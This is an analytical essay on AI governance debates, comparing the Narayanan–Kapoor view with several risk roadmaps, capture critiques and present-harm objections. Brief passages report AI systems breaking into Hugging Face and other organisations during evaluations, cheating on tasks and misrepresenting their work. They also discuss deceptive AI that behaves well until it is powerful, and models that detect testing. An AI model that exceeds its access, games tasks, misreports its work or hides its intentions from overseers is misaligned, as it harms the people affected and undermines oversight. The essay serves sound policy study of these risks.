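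Much of the control they want therefore lies outside the model. A model asked for a persuasive email cannot distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, but mail filters, safer browsers and staff training can stop the fraud whether a person or an AI wrote the message. For AI agents, the equivalents include actions that people can undo, monitors that call in a human when something looks wrong, and automatic cut-offs. Another is limiting an agent's access to what its task needs, which is also one of the Singapore principles for agents.

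Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will outclass people who have AI to help them. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) objects that this is true by definition, because any improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in the person using it. It adds that in chess, the human partner stopped contributing anything around 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this about chess but think few real-world tasks resemble it. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

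*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) already challenges the second prediction. It found that AI beat debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. Narayanan and Kapoor had written in 2025, about an earlier experiment, that people often give to charity voluntarily. So the prediction still stands, but it covers less than a reader might assume.

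Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system does vast harm against its developer's intentions, a "speculative" risk. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle whether it is, as further measurements did for an asteroid that astronomers once gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth. They also expect organisations to try AI systems in minor roles before trusting them with major ones, so a robot that stole paperclips because its owner had asked for them quickly would never be given a major role.

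A system that behaved well only until it had enough power would pass such trials. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this deception as an engineering problem that developers can tackle by examining the model's internals and using other AI systems to detect it. The AI Futures Project agrees for systems of roughly human ability. For much more capable ones, it compares the plan to relying on good passwords against a state intelligence service. Casper and Mindermann report that some models can tell when someone is testing them, which is a reason for caution even before systems become that capable.

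### Which of the *Science* paper's measures they would accept

Since experts will probably keep disagreeing, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help, or at least do no harm, if their own assumptions turn out wrong. They want governments to gather evidence to reduce uncertainty, build resilience, and avoid restrictions on freedom that reasonable people could reject.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor readily support incident reporting, whistleblower protection and transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems. They are less supportive of monitoring the computers that train models, which they expect to become impractical as training gets cheaper.

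They also support audits, before deployment and at intervals afterwards. But they would regulate mainly the use of AI, because the developer of a general-purpose model cannot foresee every setting in which people will use it. The *Science* paper's audits would start earlier, while the model is in development.

Safety cases fit their view less well. Although they do not discuss safety cases by name, they agree with Marchant and Stevens, two scholars who compared ways of governing new technologies, that assessing AI risks before deployment is too difficult to base policy on. Bengio and colleagues see much the same difficulty but conclude that the developer should bear the burden of proof.

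Narayanan and Kapoor think liability works better for AI than precaution does, but they have reservations because it can be hard to establish what caused a harm, and fear of lawsuits may discourage useful products.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject licences to build or distribute powerful models, which they see as a form of nonproliferation, the attempt to keep powerful AI in few hands. They argue that the knowledge is already widespread, that malicious developers can ignore the rules, and that relying on a few models exposes everyone to the same weaknesses. But they approve of licences for particular uses. The threat of losing a licence helped to discipline self-driving car companies, and Cruise fell behind Waymo in large part because it lost one.

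The essay does not discuss a legal power to halt development. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2026 in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, offers criteria for judging one. They consider government action more extraordinary, and so in need of stronger justification, the more it acts before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible, and bypasses normal lawmaking. An emergency order to stop all training might do all three. If a legislature granted the power, and a regulator used it only after a model had shown a dangerous ability, a weaker justification could be enough. They might therefore accept a narrow version of what the *Science* paper proposes, though the burden would still fall on developers rather than on the people who misuse their models.

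This is not an argument against regulating AI in general. A review in Jotwell, a journal where legal scholars recommend recent work, notes that their case does not extend to laws on existing harms such as deepfakes or environmental damage.

### Resilience and restriction

In the 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restricting access to dangerous capabilities can delay their spread by "a few months, not years", roughly the lag that Casper and Mindermann report between the best closed models and open-weight ones. Narayanan and Kapoor write that nuclear nonproliferation has worked better because a bomb needs enriched uranium, while the core techniques of AI are public. To keep powerful models scarce, governments would have to control open-weight releases and even paid access to closed models.

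They would put the effort into defence. For years, free tools have found software flaws faster than any unaided human, and defenders have benefited most because they can test their own systems from the inside. For biological weapons, they suggest better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and tighter tracking of dangerous materials. They admit that schools, hospitals and power grids are badly defended against AI-assisted attacks, and that the American government has so far done little about it.

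That admission weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison of restriction with resilience. They criticise restriction on the assumption that governments will enforce it imperfectly, but resilience needs competent government too, across far more agencies. Restriction and resilience can also work together. A delay of a few months is useful if hospitals spend it repairing their software, and they themselves say that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. The roadmaps do not require a choice between the two approaches, since both the *Science* paper and the 2026 Singapore Consensus include resilience.

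Their defences are designed largely against people who misuse AI, and they expect the same defences to work against misaligned AI systems. The AI Futures Project objects that these defences fail if the AI systems running them are also misaligned.

### Can AI agents do research?

The September 2026 roadmap poses a harder problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, because an intelligence explosion would begin inside AI companies, and slow adoption by hospitals and factories would not delay it. Both worked on a test of whether AI agents can do the research that such an explosion would require.

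*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) introduced shadow evaluations. In these, an AI agent tries to answer the central question of a research paper that is not yet public, and the researchers who wrote the paper review the answer as they would a conference submission. The agent cannot look up the findings, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question. Most earlier tests used tasks that software can score automatically, which leaves out much of research. Others sent AI-written papers to anonymous reviewers, whose verdicts are inconsistent. When the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, it found that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review.

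Kirgis and colleagues used two submissions to NeurIPS 2026. One was about the personas language models take on and how well developers can control them. The other was about how to detect when the tabular data a model receives has shifted from the data it was built for. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use, further credit for experiments, a virtual computer and access to the open web.

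The original authors rejected both papers, giving the first a score of 2 out of 6 and the second a 1. The agents had handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments, although most collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. The agents' first ideas also resembled the researchers' own.

The agents lacked judgement about which ideas to pursue. They dropped their more ambitious ideas after small, weak tests, and did not start again when the remaining approach went badly. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent failed to build a detector and wrote a paper arguing that none could exist. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both finished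 with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues report a very small sample of five runs on two questions. These were two pilots, the two runs above, and a check on the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in similar ways except that it used up its $3,000 in just over two days. The reviewers are co-authors of the study, had their own preferred answers, and knew that an AI system had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team, including Narayanan and Kapoor, are known for thinking that runaway superintelligence is unlikely any time soon. Bias could have lowered the scores, but it probably does not explain the rejections, because the agents' own reviewing system never accepted a draft either.

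The result's implications for an intelligence explosion are less certain. Kirgis and colleagues do not know how much of AI development needs open-ended research and how much comes from steadily improving a known score, which agents already do well. Anthropic's figure of 26% for research and development work is compatible with their finding if most of that work is engineering. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model, and newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, have come out since. The study is good evidence that full automation of AI research had not arrived by mid-2026, but it provides no evidence about *r*, which describes what would happen afterwards.

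### If AI speeds up its own development

The AI Futures Project expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years. AI companies face little regulation, know the tools better than anyone and can use a new model immediately, so the obstacles that slow AI adoption in a hospital hardly affect them. The group argues that limits inferred from past technologies may not hold once AI speeds up its own development. Self-driving cars took two decades because current systems need so much data, but a teenager learns to drive in a few months, so such a long delay is not inevitable.

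Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI research to become automated gradually. The AI Futures Project agrees that there will be no sudden jump, but argues that gradual change can still be dangerously steep, like the face of Mount Everest.

Narayanan and Kapoor's more basic answer is that their thesis holds however fast methods improve, because risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, not while companies develop it. This is the weakest step in their argument. METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face the month before, during a cybersecurity evaluation and before any customer was using them for the task. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply, perhaps rightly, that tighter limits on the agents' access would have prevented the break-in. That would support their remedy, but not the idea that slow adoption gives society time to prepare.

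The AI Futures Project replies that a company with superintelligence could use it to overcome the remaining bottlenecks, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. Nobody can test this claim on present systems, and it assumes that the loop has already succeeded. The shadow evaluations also give some reason to doubt the early end of the two-to-ten-year range.

Slow adoption outside the laboratories is therefore very weak evidence about the risk inside them. It is also weak evidence about misuse, since Narayanan and Kapoor concede that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to change. It matters more for jobs, and for how many banks, hospitals and power grids an uncontrolled system could reach through access people had already given it.

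Rising benchmark scores do not show which of the two views is right, because both sides expect capabilities to rise. A disappointing model does not show this either. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that readers who adopted their view because GPT-5 disappointed them may have misunderstood it.

Better evidence would come from shadow evaluations that use current models, cover many more papers and rely on reviewers who do not know which submissions are by AI. If agents passed those, and AI methods then improved much faster than growth in computing power could explain, the AI Futures Project would have the stronger case. If agents did most of the research and progress hardly sped up, something else would be limiting it, and Narayanan and Kapoor's account of earlier technologies would apply inside the laboratories too. A third kind of evidence is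 whether limits on access keep working as agents become more capable.

Much of this evidence would appear first inside AI companies. Chan and colleagues want those companies to report how much of their research AI systems do, and Narayanan and Kapoor want laws that produce evidence about AI. The AI Futures Project, which calls Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies", also supports transparency, incident reports and whistleblower protection. A government can require all of these without deciding who is right, but it would have to decide before requiring licences to build models. Narayanan and Kapoor still advise policymakers to be ready to change their policies if AI develops differently than expected.

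## Do the roadmaps serve the leading companies?

Licences to build powerful models, which Narayanan and Kapoor reject, are also the measure that critics most often expect to help the companies already building them. Their suspicion extends beyond licences to the whole subject of extreme risk, and it usually takes one of three forms:

- **Marketing.** A company that calls its product dangerous also tells customers and investors that the product is powerful.
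- **Capture.** Leading companies want rules that burden their rivals, above all start-ups and developers of open-weight models.
- **Unintended help.** Scientists who call for regulation make such rules easier to pass, whatever they intend.

Critics often treat these three claims as one, but each needs its own evidence. A warning could help sell a product even if no legislature acted on it, and a scientist could help a company without knowing it. Some critics accept one of the claims and deny another.

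### Warnings as advertising

Timnit Gebru, the computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, argues that AI executives use talk of superintelligence as marketing. On 1 October 2026 she told Goodman (2026), in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are "marketing their systems as all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" when they should be discussing faulty, unreliable ones. Several of the executives she was criticizing had just signed voluntary safety standards at the White House. In a November interview with Gebru, *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, Duran (2026) asked whether the whole apocalyptic story was a marketing scheme to seize natural resources and consolidate power.

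LeCun, by contrast, thinks warnings about AI risk hurt the industry. He told Forlini that saying AI can kill everyone is "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". A column in Perfil notes that he also called Amodei "honest", as well as "deluded" and "crazy". The investor Gavin Baker complained in August 2026 that Amodei's warnings were turning the public against AI and adding to opposition to new data centres.

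Both sides could be partly right, because a warning that frightens voters may still impress an investor. Sales figures do not settle the question. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $65 billion in August 2026, more than seven times its level at the end of 2025. But he attributes this partly to demand for its coding tools, which programmers can test for themselves.

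The *Science* paper would do little to promote the companies' products, since Bengio and his co-authors write that current systems lack important capabilities. The September 2026 paper is easier to criticize as serving the companies, because Chan and colleagues rely on Anthropic's and OpenAI's own accounts of how much research the companies' systems do, and those figures would also appeal to investors. But they also write that AI systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, and that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that OpenAI's experienced researchers can complete.

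### Strict rules or weak ones

For at least three years, LeCun has accused leading AI companies of seeking regulatory capture. In October 2023, he accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of "massive corporate lobbying" that could leave a few companies in control of AI, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta's chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023). When Anthropic warned of an AI-powered cyberattack in November 2025, he saw the warning as an attempt to get legislators to restrict open models. "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture," he wrote to a US senator, as Fortune (2025) reported. By October 2026, he was more worried about regulatory capture than about extinction, according to De Agostini's *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* (2026).

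David Sacks, an investor and President Trump's former AI adviser, makes the same charge against Anthropic. According to Kahn, Sacks thinks the company uses fear to win strict rules that only it can easily comply with. Amodei and Altman have supported a regulator modelled on FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers under federal supervision. Sacks replied that this would really be a government agency with a veto over new models and would protect established firms from competition, according to Shortform's *Dario Defends Himself, Datacenter Panic, AI Doomer Trap, Senate Toss-Up* (2026), a summary of a podcast he co-hosts.

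Gebru also speaks of regulatory capture, but she fears weak rules that the leading companies would write for themselves. She says the companies are lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation" so that nobody holds them liable under existing laws. LeCun and Sacks instead fear strict rules that small rivals cannot afford, and the companies' lobbying record can't easily support both concerns.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) annotated 100 news articles and counted 249 instances of what they classed as capture by governments and "Big AI". The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, is red tape, or threatens the national interest. All three are arguments for fewer rules, which supports Gebru's version over LeCun's. But the count depends on the researchers' own categories and on what journalists chose to report, so it does not measure how much influence each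 argument had.

### Help that nobody intends

In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the best-known version of the claim that warnings about AI risk unintentionally help the leading companies. He borrowed the phrase "Baptists and bootleggers" from the economist Bruce Yandle, who used it to explain American bans on Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the bans for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because legal shops had to close. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists sincerely believe AI is dangerous, and the bootleggers are executives who want rules that hold back their competitors. Fortune (2023) said he used straw men and was too relaxed about AI's real harms, but that the analogy was worth thinking about.

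LeCun applied the idea to two of the authors by name. In the October 2023 exchange about corporate lobbying, he told Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were giving ammunition to people who wanted to ban open AI research. Hinton and Bengio had published the first version of the *Science* paper that month, but LeCun was responding to their public warnings and did not discuss the paper's proposals.

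The roadmaps could serve the leading companies without anyone being dishonest, so the authors' good faith does not answer this criticism. Whether the roadmaps would help those companies depends on how the proposed rules would affect competition.

### What a motive can show

An argument is not wrong just because its author has a motive for making it. Chan and colleagues' case for a possible intelligence explosion depends partly on *r*, the returns to research effort, and anyone can look at the data behind the estimates of *r*. Whether the calculation is right does not depend on who pays the authors, even if it is OpenAI.

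Testimony is different, because the listener has to take the speaker's word. A warning is strong evidence only if the speaker is much more likely to give it when the danger is real than when it is not. If 100 of 1,000 possible dangers are real, a company that profits from alarm might warn of 90 of the real ones and 720 of the others. Its warning should then raise a listener's estimate of the chance of danger from 10% to only about 11%. A scientist with nothing to gain might warn of 60 of the real dangers and 180 of the others, so the same warning from the scientist should raise the estimate to 25%.

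These percentages are invented, but they show how far a warning can be discounted. The company's warning is nearly worthless as evidence, yet it does not make the danger less likely. Critics go too far if they treat the company's self-interest as a reason to feel safe.

A company's claims deserve the most discounting when outsiders cannot check them. One example is Anthropic's figure that its systems lead 26% of its research and development, and Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings. There is less reason to discount admissions that embarrass the company, such as Anthropic's July 2026 disclosure that its models had broken into three organisations.

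Skeptics can have commercial interests too, so the same discount has to apply to them. When LeCun first accused his rivals of regulatory capture, he was chief AI scientist at Meta, which was releasing its Llama models openly. He now chairs AMI Labs, which has raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026). The column in Perfil cites his commercial interest against him and adds that his company may release open models itself. His argument about open models may still be correct, but his assurance that there is nothing to fear deserves somewhat less weight because of that interest.

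### The authors' interests

The *Science* paper has 25 authors, none of whom listed a frontier developer as an affiliation. Three declared ties to such companies in the acknowledgments. Jeff Clune was a senior research adviser to Google DeepMind, Anca Dragan had joined Google DeepMind after the manuscript was written, and Gillian Hadfield had advised OpenAI on policy until 2023. Four others had roles in other technology businesses: Dawn Song at Oasis Labs, Trevor Darrell at Prompt AI, Pieter Abbeel at the robotics company Covariant, and Shai Shalev-Shwartz at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. David Krueger had joined the board of the Center for AI Policy, a non-profit that lobbied for AI regulation. That gave him an advocate's interest, which can also bias judgement.

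The September 2026 paper has closer ties to the industry. Four of its 22 authors list a leading AI company as an affiliation:

| Author | Affiliation |
|---|---|
| Jakub Pachocki | OpenAI, chief scientist |
| Jack Clark | Anthropic, co-founder |
| Anton Korinek | Anthropic and the University of Virginia |
| Eric Horvitz | Microsoft, chief scientific officer |

Infocom, a Greek technology publication, reports that Pachocki, Clark and Horvitz signed in a personal capacity, so their employers do not have to endorse the text. The financial interest remains, however. Clark also co-wrote *When AI Builds Itself*, one of the Anthropic reports that the paper cites as evidence of automation. Readers therefore have good reason to want outside checks on the company figures. The authors ask for such checks, including mandatory reporting and independent auditors inside companies like Pachocki's and Clark's.

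In the 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues also drew on company ideas. They want regulators to concentrate on the few most powerful systems, and they cite two papers in support. One is by Anthropic researchers, including Amodei and Clark. The other is by academics, company staff and others, including Sara Hooker, who now criticizes company calls for a slowdown. These citations show that people at the companies helped shape the idea of frontier regulation, but not that such regulation helps the companies.

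### A fixed cost and an exemption

Whether a rule favours large companies depends a good deal on how its cost grows with company size. The sound part of Sacks's argument is that a cost that is the same for every developer burdens small companies more. If safety cases, audits and the staff to handle them cost every developer $10 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.02% of it on them. A company with $100 million in revenue would spend 10%, a share 500 times larger, which could wipe out its profit.

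Kahn accepts that large firms find compliance easier, but doubts that this settles the matter. He notes that restaurant chains also handle food-safety rules more easily than family restaurants do, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison works less well for frontier models, because few companies can afford to train one even without regulation.

Legislators can also exempt small firms. Illinois's SB 315 is aimed at developers with revenue over $500 million. With the same $10 million cost, a threshold at that level has this effect:

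| Annual revenue | Burden without an exemption | Burden with an exemption up to $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 10% | 0% |
| $499 million | 2% | 0% |
| $501 million | 2% | 2% |
| $1 billion | 1% | 1% |
| $50 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% |

The start-up no longer pays anything, so the usual capture argument doesn't apply to it. The heaviest burden now falls on a company just over the revenue threshold, which pays a share of its revenue 100 times larger than the giant does. A company that grows from $499 million to $501 million adds $2 million in sales but takes on $10 million in costs. Phasing in the duties as revenue grows would soften this jump.

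Revenue is also a rough measure of how dangerous a company's systems are. AMI Labs has raised more than a billion dollars from investors but had not released a product as of October 2026, so a revenue threshold would exclude it however capable its systems became.

Bengio and colleagues want to spare "small, predictable AI models" and low-risk academic research from undue bureaucracy, and they consider scrutiny most urgent for systems trained on billion-dollar supercomputers. Their plan would protect most start-ups, but not a small company that trained a frontier model. Chan and colleagues also think stronger reporting and auditing duties are most warranted for companies at or near the frontier of automated research, and they leave the exact threshold to policymakers.

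The costs of other proposals in the *Science* paper would vary by company. Each company would set aside a third of its AI research budget, and liability would grow with the harm it causes. If regulators adopted the whole plan, large companies would gain an advantage mainly from safety cases, audits and licences at the frontier, because a newcomer would have to pay for them before it earned anything.

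### Open-weight models

An exemption for small developers may not protect small companies that depend on other developers' open weights. A start-up can download a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, then adapt it for its own customers. If regulation led the original developer to stop releasing weights, the start-up would have no compliance costs, but it would lose its independence because it would have to buy access from one of the leading companies.

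LeCun's case for open models rests on this danger. While he was at Meta, he blamed calls for regulation on a "superiority complex" among companies that trust only themselves to develop AI safely, according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*. Sacks frames the choice as whether AI is too powerful to distribute or too powerful to centralise. The main argument against open release is still that nobody can recall the weights once they are released.

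The *Science* paper does not propose a general ban on open weights, but Bengio and colleagues want governments to be ready to "mandate access controls" for exceptionally capable future systems and to require security that can resist state-backed hackers. A developer could hardly meet those demands and also let anyone download the model. The plan would therefore keep such systems in few hands, at least until adequate protections existed, and to that extent LeCun is right.

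Chan and colleagues recognise the danger of such concentration. They write that the spread of capabilities could help preserve checks on power, and they worry that an intelligence explosion could give one company or state a decisive lead. But they also propose isolated networks to stop anyone stealing the weights of systems that automate AI research. They therefore have to weigh the danger of releasing a model against the danger of concentrating control of it, and neither paper says how capable a model must be before the first danger outweighs the second.

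Amodei told his critics in August 2026 that he wants rules to allow open-weight models while addressing their specific risks. He added that open weights only partly solve the problem of concentration, because people still need expensive computers to run them. That is true of the largest models, but a university or hospital can rent computers from many suppliers, while it can get a closed model only on the owner's terms.

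### What the companies lobbied for

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, although it was a good opportunity to get strict rules if the leading companies wanted them as a barrier to rivals. State senator Scott Wiener's 2024 bill would have required safety plans and the ability to shut down a model, but only for developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. Hinton and Bengio supported it a few months after the *Science* paper appeared. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic first asked for changes, and after Wiener made many of them, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

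Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it applied only to the largest models. That limit protected small developers from a compliance burden, but he argued that it could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might prove just as dangerous.

OpenAI's position on regulation has changed more than once. Altman suggested a licensing agency to the US Senate in May 2023, but two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. On 9 September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* that the company wanted binding regulation. By then its agents had hacked Hugging Face, and it had rated its own Astra model a critical cybersecurity risk. OpenAI may have changed its mind because of this evidence, but it may also prefer a single national law to stricter laws in several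 states. The best sign of that preference would be a request that Congress override the state laws.

Anthropic has been more consistent. Amodei publicly opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI rules in June 2025, and the company endorsed California's law on frontier developers that September. According to Kahn, Amodei says he tries to design proposals that slow the leading companies and favour smaller ones, with exemptions based on revenue or training costs. Someone who wanted to shut out start-ups would not ask for those exemptions, but the exemptions do little for a rival almost as large as the leading companies.

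California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, is closer to what Gebru fears. Private bodies approved by the state would have certified AI developers, and certified companies would have had a defence in injury lawsuits. Fathom, a non-profit, was the idea's main promoter, so the bill is weak evidence about what frontier developers wanted. But the scheme resembles the "regulatory markets" that Hadfield and Clark proposed in a 2023 paper. Bengio and colleagues cite that paper in their *Science* article, but they did not adopt the legal defence, which would weaken the liability they ask for.

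Political donations from the AI industry have also gone to both sides of the debate over regulation. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes most state regulation of AI, started in 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act on frontier models. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

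### Amodei's call to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic immediately committed to having the evaluators. According to ANI, Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Musk posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg suggested a few days later that the industry did not need to slow down, and Trump rejected new guardrails.

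Hooker, a former Google employee who co-founded the start-up Adaption, told NDTV that a group of large companies would dictate the pace to everyone else. In her view, a company cannot ask others to stop while claiming that it alone is responsible enough to continue. She recalled that Altman once thought GPT-2 too dangerous to release, although the model now seems quaint. She expects a slowdown to be largely cosmetic because capable models are already in wide use.

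Hooker's objection is strongest against coordination on pace. If competitors agree to release better products more slowly, each can keep its position with less effort, whatever their reason for agreeing. The objection is weaker against outside evaluators, who add costs and scrutiny at the companies that accept them. It also fits the September 2026 paper less well than the essay, because Chan and colleagues leave limits on progress to policymakers and suggest wider public input as a possible condition for further development. Hooker's own company could lose from a slowdown, so her self-interest is as much a reason for caution as Amodei's.

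Taken together, the companies' conduct fits neither version of the capture theory completely:

| Conduct | Capture through strict rules (LeCun, Sacks) | Capture through self-regulation (Gebru) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Google and Meta oppose SB 1047 | Does not predict it | Predicts it |
| Anthropic endorses California's 2025 law | Predicts it | Does not predict it |
| Amodei supports exemptions for smaller developers | Does not predict it | Neutral |
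| OpenAI's president funds opponents of state rules | Does not predict it | Predicts it |
| OpenAI asks for mandatory national rules | Predicts it | Predicts it only if they replace stricter laws |
| Company heads sign voluntary standards at the White House | Does not predict it | Predicts it |

Gebru's version explains the companies' conduct better, but an ordinary dislike of regulation would explain most of it too. Anthropic's support for binding rules is consistent with both LeCun's theory and a sincere belief that AI is dangerous, and lobbying records cannot show which explains it. Companies have also paused profitable work on safety grounds and withdrawn earlier promises to pause, and it is hard to explain both with a single motive.

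Bengio and colleagues call voluntary rules a limitation of existing policy and ask for enforceable ones, so Gebru's charge does not fit the text of their *Science* paper. LeCun's charge does fit its proposals for licences and access controls for the most capable systems. The larger danger is that legislators adopt only part of the plan. A law that kept the licences and access controls but dropped liability and outside auditors would protect the leading companies from new rivals and from lawsuits.

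## Do the roadmaps neglect present harms?

AI ethics researchers also object to extreme-risk warnings for a reason that does not depend on who profits from them. In a WIRED interview on 11 September 2026, Timnit Gebru argued that stories about extinction can distract from present harms and from the people accountable for them, according to NeoTeo's *Timnit Gebru says AI doom talk can obscure today’s harms* (2026). Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue* reports that she told CNN in a separate interview that talk of future autonomous machines draws attention away from algorithmic discrimination and the power of a few technology companies. The linguist Emily Bender made a similar charge against AI companies in May 2026. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes her on the environmental destruction and labour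 exploitation that she thinks their warnings hide.

*Nature* had made the same argument in a June 2023 editorial headlined "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" (Price 2024, *Big bang, low bar*). None of these critics was discussing a roadmap. The editorial appeared almost a year before the *Science* paper, and Gebru and Bender were criticising public debate and company marketing.

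Their charge combines two claims. The first is that the documents leave out present harms, which anyone can check by reading them. The second is that talk of extreme risk draws attention, money or lawmaking away from present harms. Either claim could be true of a roadmap without the other.

### What the documents cover

In their *Science* paper, Bengio and colleagues name misinformation, discrimination and surveillance, and they write that dealing with present and future harms is "not a question of either/or", because the two often have similar mechanisms and solutions. The paper therefore does not ignore present harms altogether.

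They propose much less for these harms, though. The paper contains nine research areas and, if each separate request counts once, thirteen governance measures:

| Part of the plan | Proposals | Aimed at discrimination, misinformation or surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| Research areas | 9 | 2 |
| Government insight (whistleblower protection, incident reports, registration, monitoring, auditors' access) | 5 | 0 |
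| Safety cases, liability and if-then commitments | 3 | 0 |
| Powers over exceptionally capable systems | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 22 | 2 |

One of the two research areas covers methods to reduce bias. The other, on resilience, includes tools against biological attacks, cyberattacks and large-scale influence operations, which often spread misinformation. No proposal deals specifically with surveillance.

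A more generous count adds five measures, for a total of seven. Liability for foreseeable harm could cover a model that discriminates, and whistleblowers, incident reports, outside auditors and a register of training data could help expose one. But these five measures apply mainly to frontier developers, while much present harm comes from simpler systems. A bank can discriminate against borrowers with a small statistical model, the kind that Bengio and colleagues would spare from heavy scrutiny.

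Bengio and colleagues mention none of the harms on Bender's list, including the environmental damage from building and running AI systems and the treatment of the workers who label training data.

They call their proposals "a comprehensive plan" and claim that investment in safety and governance "will bear fruit on multiple fronts", so they cannot fairly reply that a short paper on extreme risks does not have to cover everything. They cite a source for the claim about investment but give no example of a safety measure that has reduced a present harm.

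The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* makes no policy proposals, but it covers a broad range of risks. According to CADE Project's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, these include scams, blackmail, sexual images made without consent, false information from chatbots and fewer job openings for people early in their careers. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* adds disinformation and early signs that reliance on AI tools weakens critical thinking. Many of these harms have already begun. Neither summary lists discrimination or surveillance, and the report covers only general-purpose AI, so a welfare office's fraud detector would fall outside its scope.

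The 2026 Singapore Consensus gives present harms the most space. Casper and Mindermann devote one policy area to child safety and image-based abuse, with four research priorities, such as filtering abuse material out of training data and measuring how often the harm occurs. Another area, on mental health and consumer protection, has five, including monitoring to identify vulnerable users and releasing chatbots gradually while testing their effects on mental health, as in clinical trials. These nine priorities equal the combined total for cyber misuse and for biological and chemical security. But all nine concern abusers or the effects of chatbots on their users, and none covers employers, landlords or police forces that use AI to make decisions about people.

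A research agenda can also do the least about harms that scientists already understand. Casper and Mindermann write that the science of preventing image-based abuse is fairly mature, but that common standards, wider adoption and safeguards that users cannot easily remove are missing. Companies could be required to adopt many of the existing tools now.

Many AI ethics researchers and roadmap authors also overlook some of what AI may do to people in the global South. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither the extinction debate nor the usual list of immediate harms adequately describes these effects. It gives the example of misinformation campaigns in Kenya, which were under way before large language models existed.

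### Extinction headlines and other worries

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 Noema essay by a group of AI researchers, responded to that year's one-sentence extinction statement. It argues that talk of extinction could distract from present harms because people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it. If prominent scientists keep talking about extinction, regulators and researchers may follow them and neglect surveillance or disinformation.

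Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. They had ChatGPT rewrite real news headlines and their opening lines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that only the content would differ. One group read five items about existential risks, another read five about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing.

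Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be. Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans. The table gives the average change in ratings among people who had read about existential risks, compared with the control group:

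| What people rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1–5) | +0.28, significant | – | +0.25, significant |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks (1–5) | +0.18, significant | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
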